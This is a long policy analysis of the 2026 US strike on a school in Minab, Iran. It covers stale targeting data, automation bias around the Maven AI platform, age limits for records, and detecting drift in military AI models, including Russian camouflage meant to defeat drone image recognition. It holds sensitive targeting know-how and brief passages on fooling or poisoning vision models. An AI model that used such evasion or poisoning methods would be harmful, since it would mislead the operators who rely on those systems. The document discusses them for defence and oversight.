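Officials initially blamed a kind of human error that is common in war and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. A week later, Albergotti made the same argument, writing that Centcom had built its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades and that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. He thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

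Albergotti's evidence is weaker than his headline suggests. Most of his sources were unnamed and knew only parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him was about how the military normally handles such a target. He also wrote six months before officials from the inquiry described how Centcom had used Maven.

Those officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about possible targets. It is not clear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, this was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, and it weakened the human checks too. A reviewer who believes software has already looked for old records will spend less time looking for them.

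Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for looking for gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but said that users of such tools often work from assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir's answer leaves unclear what users could see. If Maven displayed the Minab site without showing how old the site's classification was, the display made the mistake harder to notice, even if no contract required it to show the age. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check was technically possible.

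Other critics object mainly to the speed of the process. Before the Iran campaign, Maven was already doing in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken staff hours. Jack Shanahan, the retired officer who first ran Project Maven, told Albergotti that people may rely too heavily on machine outputs and so end up "short-circuiting critical human review". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that by using outdated intelligence, the United States failed in its legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

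If comparing one target's label with its latest image took a person half an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about one 40-hour week for 13 people. That is a small effort compared with an air campaign, and some of the hours that Maven saved could have gone toward it. The complaint about speed therefore seems stronger against the commanders' timetable than against the software, because faster software makes a short timetable possible but somebody still has to choose it.

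The parties disagree less than they appear to, because they are partly answering different questions. AI did not create the error, since the label was already wrong by 2016, a year before the Pentagon set up Project Maven. As for why nobody caught the error in 2026, the accounts of Maven and of the rushed timetable are compatible with human error.

CNN's sources say commanders overrode a system's warnings about old records, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for Maven to raise such warnings, as if none had appeared. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but not on the screens that Maven's users were watching. If commanders saw the warnings and ignored them, the military needs a rule that is harder to override, but if the warnings never reached the people who relied on Maven, engineers need to connect the systems.

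### The inquiries

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the separate command investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because an independent body had to examine the agencies involved.

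Keeping the agency from reviewing its own mistake, though defensible, made it harder for people who worked with target data to learn from it. Cohen's sources said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, while commanders who might have learned from them were still striking Iran.

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead the investigation, and a White House spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The general submitted his findings in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished and had been "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base. Even if Cooper's description is accurate, the target record wrongly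 listed the school as a naval facility.

President Trump said in July that it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he doubted any report could be conclusive. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said officials meant to hold the Pentagon's report until after the congressional elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. That week, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case that victims' families have brought against the United States.

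In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. The mission found that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need, but the mission's criticism of the verification fits what Pentagon officials told reporters.

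### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The US government has publicly explained an earlier strike in which the databases were also out of date. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. Officers had meant to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. They had its street address, but they estimated its position with a method too imprecise for aiming bombs and chose the wrong building. The databases that should have alerted them lacked the embassy's current location, although it had moved in 1996. None of the reviews before the strike caught either mistake. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and raised the matter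 with colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

The Belgrade planners had the wrong location for their intended target, so an accurate address check could have prevented the embassy bombing. At Minab, the coordinates matched the building the planners had chosen, so rechecking them would not have revealed the mistake. Someone needed to check what the building was now used for. In both cases, the databases had missed a change from several years earlier, and one person's doubts did not reach anyone who acted on them. Tenet gave his account 11 weeks after the embassy bombing, but the Pentagon had published no account of the Minab strike after almost nine months.

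## Setting age limits on enemy information and acting on them

In Belgrade and in Minab, planners relied on database entries that had been right years earlier. An age limit makes somebody check such an entry again by a set date. The Pentagon's target-development platform already warned users about old records, but commanders reportedly approved the strikes anyway. An expiry date is therefore of little use unless people have agreed in advance what happens when it passes. The full procedure is to record when someone last observed each fact, estimate how fast such facts change, set an expiry date, show users the age, and apply the agreed rule on expiry.

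### Dating the observation

Databases commonly record when somebody last edited an entry, which can make old information look new. Suppose an analyst identified a building as a barracks in 2013 and a clerk corrected the spelling of the town in 2025. The entry would have a 2025 edit date, although nobody had looked at the building since 2013. Moving entries from one database to another, such as from MIDB to MARS, could give thousands of old facts a new edit date at once.

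Communications engineers have a better measure, called the age of information. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced it in 2012 and defined it as the time since the source generated the latest update received. A satellite image taken on 1 March and delivered on 15 March is thus 14 days old on arrival, and editing it later does not reduce its age. The 2026 paper, which is about economics, uses age to work out what an old observation still implies about the present, a problem that targeting analysts also face.

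Each fact in a record needs its own date, because a building's coordinates stay the same while its use may change. The record should also include the type of evidence for each fact, because a satellite image can confirm that a building is still standing but may not show who works inside.

The database also needs a rule for resetting dates. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 and left the entry as it was. If each review had reset the date, the record would have looked current on the day of the strike. To reset the date on a fact, a reviewer should have to cite new evidence about that fact, and the new date should be the date of the evidence.

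### How quickly records go out of date

Suppose a certain kind of fact changes at random, at an average rate *r*. If we divide a record's age *t* into *n* short intervals, the chance of a change in any one interval is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*), the probability that a record of age *t* is still current.

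If analysts refresh every record at intervals of *T*, the records' ages are spread evenly between 0 and *T*. The average share still current is the mean of e^(−*rt*) over that range:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

Suppose an enemy changes its tactics every 60 days on average, so *r* is 1/60 per day. With an update every 30 days, roughly the minimum that Cruz and colleagues recommend, *rT* is 0.5 and the records are current 79% of the time. On the last day before each update, the chance that they are current is only 61%.

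Analysis and testing add to the information's age. If they take 14 days, the information is between 14 and 44 days old while in use, and the average is multiplied by e^(−14/60), or 0.79.

| Time between updates | Share current, no delay | Share current, 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 79% | 62% |
| 7 days | 94% | 75% |

Monthly updates without delay are slightly better than weekly updates that arrive two weeks late. An office with a slow approval process may gain more by shortening it than by collecting data more often.

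Delays of minutes can matter for threats to aircraft. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If an enemy radar stays in one place for two hours on average (an invented figure), its reported position is right 81% of the time after 25 minutes and nearly always after three seconds. Faster delivery does not fix a building label that was already ten years old when the software retrieved it.

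Buildings change slowly, but their records can stay in use for years. If 2% of facilities change use each year (also an invented figure), a list of 1,000 sites would have about 130 wrong labels after seven years and about 180 after ten. Most of the mislabeled sites would probably not be schools, since a barracks can also become a warehouse.

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, studied the same problem for local copies of data that somebody else controls and may change at any time. They defined two measures of freshness, compared refresh policies mathematically, and tested their analysis on data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. Their new policy kept the copies much fresher than the policies then in use. Assuming that changes arrive at random is reasonable for web pages but less safe for enemy forces.

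The rate at which records go out of date is unlikely to stay constant. Tactics change faster once fighting starts, so a rate measured in peacetime makes wartime records look more reliable than they are. Changes also come in groups. If an enemy orders 50 launchers to disperse on the same night, all 50 recorded positions become wrong together, and a long-run average of 79% overstates how many are correct the next morning.

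The formula for the average also assumes that each refresh finds every change. Suppose a check detects 80% of changes in use. A seven-year-old label has a 13% chance of being wrong before the check. If the check finds nothing, that chance falls to about 3%, so resetting the label's age to zero would overstate the improvement.

### Choosing the expiry date

An office that wants a record to have at least a probability *p* of being current can rearrange the formula to get the longest acceptable age, −ln(*p*)/*r*. The rates in this table are illustrative.

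| Fact | Assumed rate of change | Age limit for 90% | Age limit for 95% | Age limit for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a mobile launcher | Every 2 days | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 29 minutes |
| Enemy tactics | Every 60 days | 6 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| Use of a building | 2% a year | 5.3 years | 2.6 years | 6 months |

Even a weekly update can't keep the tactics within the 90% limit. When the age limit is shorter than the update cycle, a manager must speed up the updates, accept a lower probability, or stop using the data for decisions that need the higher one. Lengthening the limit to fit the schedule without acknowledging the lower probability would defeat the limit's purpose.

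The choice of *p* should depend on what happens if the record is wrong. A 99% standard still allows ten wrong labels in 1,000. Where an error could kill a building full of people, an age limit can restrict which records staff put forward, but someone should still look at recent evidence before the strike.

To estimate *r*, analysts need a random sample of old records and fresh evidence about each. If they re-examine 500 labels after three years and find that 30 (6%) have changed, the rate is −ln(0.94)/3, or about 2% a year. The sample must be random because analysts tend to re-examine sites that already look suspicious, which would inflate the estimate. If none of 100 labels changed in a year, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

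Expiry dates are also common in commercial computing, where software keeps a local copy of data for a set time and then fetches it again. Mao, Iyer and colleagues write in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* that such timers are the standard way to keep copies reasonably fresh but are impractical for applications that need fresher data, and they propose an adaptive policy instead. Fixed timers have a weakness in military use because a record can become doubtful long before its expiry date.

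A record should therefore expire as soon as there is evidence against it. Under this rule, the analyst's 2019 remark about Minab would have changed the entry's status that day, even if nobody had time to find out what the building had become. The rule takes little work to follow because an analyst needs much less evidence to doubt a label than to replace it. But it only works if the tool that holds the remarks can change the status of the database entry. Some events should also make whole groups of records expire, such as a reorganisation of the enemy's navy or the first sighting of a new missile.

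### Showing the age to the user

The age of each fact should appear beside it on the screen where people choose targets. Users also need to see the age limit, because three years is acceptable for some facts and far too old for others. A building label halfway through its limit is more reliable than a launcher position that was recorded this morning and expired two hours later.

When a recommendation depends on several facts, the display should give the age of the oldest one that matters. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the screen showed only the date of the latest input, the data on nearly every target would look current, even for a target whose label nobody had checked for a decade.

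The software should also attach the data's age to every copy, including any coordinates that staff export. Central Command officers reportedly did not check the old data behind the Minab coordinates against current images or intelligence, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. Once the coordinates were in a strike plan, nobody could have told from them alone that the data behind them were old.

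### What happens when the date passes

Someone has to decide before a crisis what happens when enemy information expires, because an officer with a strike list due in an hour has a strong incentive to pick the quickest option.

| Choice | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The aid can't propose a strike until somebody renews the record | Planned attacks on fixed sites | A real threat may go unanswered |
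| Re-check | The record joins a queue for an analyst | Peacetime maintenance | The queue can grow faster than staff clear it |
| Restrict use | The record can prompt a search or a warning, but not a strike | Mobile weapons and enemy capabilities | The software must know what each user is doing |
| Accept with a named signature | One officer approves the record and gives a reason | Urgent targets | Approval can become routine |

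Blocking old records seems the best default for planned attacks on fixed sites. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, who distinguishes between targets that appear in combat and targets that planners chose beforehand. Haste is harder to excuse for targets chosen beforehand, especially when a country starts the operation by choice, because the attacker sets the date. A commander could object that blocking old records might leave air-defence sites intact and get aircrews killed. That risk is a strong reason to check those sites first and to keep the signature available for them, but it doesn't justify exempting the whole list.

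The same default would be dangerous for other data. The rule for each kind of data should favour the mistake that does less harm. An old entry on a no-strike list should stay in force until someone shows that the protected use has ended. Otherwise, a hospital would lose its protection because nobody had checked it recently. A ship's decision aid also shouldn't discard an expired missile range. If the expired record gives 120 kilometres, it is safer to treat that as a minimum and alert the crew to launchers somewhat farther away.

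The signature option needs the most care. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want human operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage. Personal responsibility should make people more careful, but Minab is a reason not to rely on it alone, since staff there reportedly already needed a senior officer's approval to use a flagged site.

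A stricter version would require a separate signature for each record. The officer would see which fact had expired and how old it was, and would write down why the strike could not wait. Someone outside the command would receive a count of these approvals. If a list held 300 expired records and each approval took two minutes, the officer would need ten hours, whereas one signature for the whole list takes seconds. The extra time would push the commander to decide which of the 300 were urgent.

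### The cost of refreshing, and what to check first

A strict age limit soon produces a backlog, and the United States has twice had to clear one in a hurry. In the mid-2010s, its target data on Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old. The Los Angeles Times describes the area as historically low-priority, and US forces had little battle experience there. At the illustrative rate of 2% a year, 18% of labels would be wrong after 10 years and 33% after 20. Priorities set in peacetime can leave a military with its worst data on the country where it next fights.

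Rapidly deteriorating relations with Washington prompted the North Korean update, which took more than a year for several thousand targets. If there were 3,000 targets and comparing each label with an image took half an hour, the comparisons would have taken 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Much of the effort must have gone elsewhere, presumably into obtaining clear images and other intelligence and resolving doubtful cases. A manager who budgets only for the time analysts spend on these comparisons will probably underestimate the job badly.

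At the same half hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, as estimated earlier for Minab. Suppose a command has only 200 hours, enough for 400 checks. Its list contains 600 fixed sites with seven-year-old labels, 300 fixed sites with one-year-old labels and 100 mobile launchers, which crews must locate on the day. If 2% of fixed-site labels become wrong each year, about 78 of the older labels and 6 of the newer ones are wrong. Assuming staff catch every error in the labels they check, they would correct about 37 by checking 400 fixed sites at random, or about 52 by starting with the oldest labels. Leaving the 200 unchecked old sites off the first day's list would remove another 26 wrong labels, so about 6 would remain.

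Age shouldn't be the only criterion for deciding which sites to recheck first, because a wrong label does more harm in some places than in others. Minab has about 76,000 people, and military installations there stand alongside residential neighbourhoods, according to NDTV. A site in such a town should be rechecked before a desert depot whose information is equally old. Sites that planners want to hit on the first day should also get priority, because there will be less time to reconsider them.

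Aydogan describes a choice to refresh mobile sites in Iran before fixed ones, which the freshness formula gives a reason to question. Suppose one position changes daily on average and another every ten days, and analysts can make 22 refreshes in 20 days. If they split the refreshes in proportion to the rates of change, 20 for the first and 2 for the second, each record is current 63% of the time. If they make 11 of each, the first record is current 46% of the time and the second 91%, which raises the average to 69%. Extra refreshes of the fast-changing record bring little benefit because it is soon wrong again.

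The comparison treats both records as equally important, which they may not be. An enemy launcher can kill people if nobody knows where it is. But staff can best deal with fast-changing facts by checking them just before use and saving routine refreshes for facts that will stay true long enough to justify the effort.

### Warning fatigue and automation bias

Most warnings about old data concern records that are still right. If 2% of labels become wrong each year, 87% of warnings on seven-year-old labels are false alarms, as are 98% of warnings triggered at a one-year limit. People who dismiss such warnings will nearly always find that nothing bad happens, so they may stop reading them, a problem known as warning fatigue.

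No public evidence shows that fatigue affected the officers who approved the Minab strike. But if the platform flagged most of the decade-old records behind the opening targets, the warning on the school would have looked like hundreds of others, so it would not have helped a hurried officer single out that record.

Raising the age limit would reduce the number of warnings, but it would also hide some real errors. It is better to keep the limit and rank the warnings by other evidence that the label is wrong. A reader can easily dismiss "Label older than five years", but "Label from 2013, new wall visible in 2016, school listed at this address" gives them something to check, and few records would produce such a warning. Warnings based on age alone can go to the maintenance queue without interrupting anyone.

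Automation bias causes the opposite error, in which users take the absence of a warning as proof that a record is sound. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that operators verify less when events move quickly and software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They also describe confirmation bias, in which people accept an output more readily when it matches their expectations. An analyst who expects to see a naval base and receives no alert has both reasons to accept the record without checking it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people who keep deferring to the software may eventually lose the skill to judge a complex case themselves.

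An added machine check can therefore make the whole process worse. Suppose human reviewers working alone miss 10% of outdated labels, and new software misses 30%. If the reviewers check the records the software passes as carefully as before, the two together miss 3%. But if the reviewers relax and find only half of the outdated labels the software missed, the two together miss 15%. In this example, the software helps only if reviewers find more than two thirds of the outdated labels it misses.

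A command could run an exercise to measure how many errors its reviewers miss because they trust the software. Trainers would plant outdated labels among ordinary training records and show half the reviewers, chosen at random, a notice that software had found no anomalies. If that group found fewer of the planted errors, the difference would show the effect of trusting the software. Having reviewers write down their own judgement of a site before they see the machine's result might help. Brennan likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, practice on planted errors would give them some experience of doing so.

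### Changes since the Minab strike

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

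These changes address several of the failures at Minab. Software that searched public sources and compared images would have had a good chance of flagging the school there. Some targeting experts had suggested automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June.

There is little evidence yet of how well the new checks work. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. Even a count would be of little use unless the Pentagon also reported how many flags were correct and how many errors the software had missed. To estimate the number of missed errors, people would have to check a random sample of cleared targets by hand. If they examined 200 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be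 as high as about 1.5%.

Some changes will be hard for any such system to detect. An office can become a clinic without a new wall or door, and a small school in a closed country may not appear on any public map. According to figures first published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions. Current models are probably better, but recognising an object is easier than working out what people do inside a building.

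Public sources carry a further risk because an enemy can edit some of them. A false map entry could make a missile depot look like a school, and if the software removed targets automatically, planting such entries would be an easy defence. Pentagon officials say Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own, so a false entry would also have to fool an analyst. Even so, every false entry takes up an analyst's time.

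The most serious gap is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building and an analyst takes the building off a strike list, the wrong label may remain in MIDB, where another command could retrieve it next year. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says targeting staff should share standardised data and "not rely on local databases", but a correction that exists only in Maven is local. Every confirmed anomaly should therefore make the original entry expire at once and create a task, with a deadline, for whoever maintains it.

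## Detecting when a model has fallen behind enemy tactics

Age limits work on records because each record holds a fact that somebody can date and replace. A trained model has no such entries, and the numbers inside it stay as they were when training ended. If the enemy has since repainted its trucks or found a new use for its drones, the model is less accurate than it was, even though its file hash still matches. Inspecting the file will not reveal the loss of accuracy, so staff have to compare the model's answers with what the enemy is doing.

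*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American and allied partner agencies, calls this decline natural and expected. The decline usually begins with losses of accuracy that seem insignificant and becomes harder to correct the longer it continues.

### A new sight or a new meaning

Let X be what the sensors record and Y the correct answer, such as "hostile". During training, a model learns how Y depends on X. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses the standard names for the ways in which what the model learned can become outdated. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a military truck painted with zebra stripes is still a military truck, but the training data included no trucks like it. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different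 answer. For example, small drone swarms that only watched the ship last month now attack it, though they look the same.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), or how common each correct answer is. It can make a model's outputs less reliable even if the model tells friend from foe as well as before. Suppose an aid catches 90% of hostile swarms and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (invented figures). If 5% of swarms are hostile, about 1 in 170 of those it passes as harmless will attack. If the hostile share rises to 40%, the figure is about 1 in 14. An officer who learned to trust the "harmless" label when few swarms were hostile would now take a much larger risk by relying on it.

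Some changes in a model's inputs have causes other than the enemy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, lists dirt on sensors, slow changes in the landscape and updates to sensor software. The NSA gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. Staff who see signs of drift should rule out these causes first, because cleaning a lens or fixing a conversion takes much less work than retraining, and retraining on the faulty readings would build the fault into the model.

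### The population stability index

The population stability index measures how far the mix of inputs has moved since training. An analyst sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Here is the calculation for drone swarms grouped by size, with invented shares.

| Swarm size | Share in training | Share now | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
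|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 20% | −0.40 | −1.10 | 0.44 |
| Total | | | | | 1.08 |

Growth and shrinkage both raise the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A common rule of thumb is to act on any index above 0.25, and 1.08 is far above that. The index doesn't measure harm, though. If the model handles small swarms as well as large ones, it may not have lost any accuracy.

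The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. If the shares of each swarm size stay at 10%, 30% and 60% but the small swarms start to attack, every difference is zero and so is the index. Finer size groups would not help, because the index uses only inputs and the change is in the correct answer for small swarms. An index on size also misses changes in paint, speed or time of day, each of which needs its own index.

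Comparisons should always include the data the model was trained on, because a gradual shift can look small from month to month. Suppose the small share rises from 10% to 50% over five months, by eight points a month, while the large share falls by the same amount. The index never exceeds 0.06 if each month is compared with the month before, but it passes 0.25 in the third month if the baseline is the training data. This is another reason to keep the training data.

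Small samples also cause trouble. With only 20 recent swarms, there is a 12% chance that none is small even if nothing has changed. The share of small swarms is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Analysts can merge groups or wait for more swarms, but waiting delays the alarm.

NSA suggests using the speed of a change to tell drift from poisoning, since gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack on the model. That is reasonable for an office network but less so for a battlefield. An army can repaint its trucks in a week without touching the model's data, and a patient enemy can send harmless swarms past a destroyer for months to teach its decision aid that swarms aren't a threat. Speed can help analysts decide where to look first, but it shouldn't be their only basis for identifying the cause.

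### Confirmed outcomes, analysts and hand-labelled samples

People can tell that the same data now mean something different only if they have evidence about the right answers. The most direct evidence is a confirmed outcome, such as what a swarm did or what a vehicle was, which they can compare with the aid's advice.

An aid might treat small swarms as harmless because only 2% of them attacked in the training data (again an invented figure). An analyst sets an alarm to sound if at least 2 of the last 20 confirmed small swarms attacked. Under the old tactics, each batch of 20 has a 6% chance of triggering the alarm. If the enemy changes tactics so that 20% attack, the chance rises to 93%. But if one small swarm arrives each day and staff need ten days to confirm what each one did, they won't have 20 confirmed swarms from after the change until day 30. By then, the ship has faced about six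 attacks from swarms that its aid classified as harmless.

Confirmation is slow in war. A swarm that turns back may have been scouting, or may have lost its signal before it could attack. Wreckage often lies in enemy territory, and cloud can hide it from satellites. The people who could check are busy with the next target. Even the Minab strike, which was under worldwide scrutiny, had reportedly not received its last-stage review four months later.

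Confirmed outcomes are also a biased sample, because the aid's advice affects which cases people examine. If the model labels a striped truck as scenery, no drone goes to look at it and no one records the miss. The record then contains mostly trucks the model found, so the model appears accurate.

Hand-labelling a random sample corrects this, provided the sample includes images in which the model found nothing. If the model is right about 80% of the time, a sample of 200 images gives its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 50 to within about 11. At a minute per image, 200 images take a little over three hours. A command could do this every week and have a figure within days instead of months. However, the method depends on analysts labelling the images correctly. An analyst can recognise a truck despite its stripes, but cannot tell from a picture of a swarm what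 its operator intends.

The best early evidence of an enemy's intentions is often a single report, such as a captured order, an intercepted conversation or an account from a unit that has just been attacked. One report has no statistical weight, but it can arrive before the first attack on the ship. There needs to be a way to get it to the people who maintain the model, for the same reason that there needed to be a way to get the 2019 remarks on Minab into the target database.

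The National Academies' committee warned against relying on a model's confidence to fall when something is wrong, because models cannot robustly detect inputs unlike their training data. A drop in average confidence is worth investigating, but steady confidence is only weak evidence that the model is up to date.

### Accuracy loss over time

Holzinger and Colletti measured how different kinds of models perform on data newer than their training data. Their main test used 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each model to tell male from female pupils using all the portraits up to a given year, then tested it on portraits from later years. They repeated this for many cut-off years and averaged the results of five training runs.

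The best image networks scored about 93% on portraits from the period they were trained through, but almost 14 points lower on later ones. The simplest network started at about 69% and lost only 7 points. Large models that other developers had trained on broad image collections, and in which the researchers changed only a small final layer, lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that accurate networks lose more because they pick out sharp local details, such as those around the eyes, which go out of date fastest. At the longest gaps between training and test portraits, all the models performed near chance.

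A model's launch score isn't enough to choose it by, but it still matters. Even after losing accuracy, the initially more accurate network beat the simple one by about 17 points on average. The more stable model becomes attractive only if a long time will pass between retrainings.

The losses varied a good deal by task. When models sorted scientific papers into seven subjects, most lost about 3 points on a 100-point measure of how well they separate the classes. Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, had reported a drop of roughly 20% on a related task. No one can therefore apply a published rate of decay to a missile-defence aid. The pupils in the Yearbook data also weren't trying to deceive the models, so an aid that faces a thinking opponent may lose accuracy in sudden steps. Holzinger and Colletti did not run formal significance tests, and they caution that model size may explain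 part of the pattern.

Their method is more applicable to military decision aids than their numbers are. They arrange the scores in a grid, with one row for each training cut-off and one column for each test period. A developer could do the same with a decision aid's archive, as in this invented example.

| Trained on data through | January test | February test | March test | April test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
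| January | 90% | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| February | 89% | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| March | 88% | 89% | 90% | 86% |

The figures to the right of the 90% in each row show that a model loses 4 or 5 points in its first month and 11 or 12 in total by its second. If commanders will not accept less than 80%, a replacement has to be in service before the second month. The figures to the left of the 90% show whether a newer model still copes with older conditions, which becomes important after fine-tuning.

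*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of accuracy before and after a date cannot distinguish a model that has failed to adapt from data that have become harder. Winter fog, for example, makes trucks harder for any model or analyst to recognise. One way to tell which has happened is to train a small trial model on recent images, then test it and the old model on other images from the same weeks. If the trial model scores 88% and the old one 75%, retraining should help. If both score 75%, the money for retraining would be better spent on another sensor.

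A model's calibration can drift as well as its accuracy. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with fields such as credit and fraud, tracks over time how well a model separates the classes and how well it is calibrated, meaning whether events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Calibration matters to an officer who sees a confidence level beside each proposed target. An aid may still rank targets in the right order even when those it rates at 90% turn out to be correct only 70% of the time. A new conversion from scores to percentages can fix that without retraining the whole model.

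### Camouflage and retraining in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest current case of an enemy trying to defeat image recognition. In June 2026, RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces had begun painting trucks with black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then increasing its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these attacks used the US-made Hornet, a drone whose operator can select an object that AI may have flagged.

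Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told the broadcaster that a recognition model learns to link colours, patterns and textures with labels, so a pattern missing from its training images would certainly affect it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said retraining would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and restart the cycle. They may already have done so, since later photographs show a truck with a swirling pattern. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), his Radionavigation Laboratory attributes the problem to the brittleness of vision models, which depend on a few very specific features.

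These are expert judgements, not counts of the striped trucks that drones missed. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether a thermal camera is also in use. Stripes in ordinary paint may do little to hide a hot engine. There is better testimony for the older trick of laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that it made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

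CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, says Ukrainian developers retrain their models "frequently" but gives no interval. According to the report, they manage this by training small models on small data sets for single tasks. These models run on cheap chips and take little time to update. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* says the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks. That estimate covers all kinds of equipment, so it is at best a rough guide to how quickly a recognition model needs replacing.

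Both the computing and the data preparation are slow. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, says that labelling and cleaning data, along with the training itself, always takes the most time and money. The more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air provide plenty of raw footage, but images of a paint scheme that appeared last week are scarce, and somebody has to find and label them.

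Developers can compare the time they take to update a model with how often the enemy changes tactics. If they need four weeks to collect, label, train and test, and the enemy repaints its trucks every six weeks, the model recognises the current pattern for two weeks in every six. Cutting the update time to two weeks would double that to four. If the enemy repaints every four weeks, a developer who needs four weeks never catches up, and the drones need another way to find trucks, such as heat or movement.

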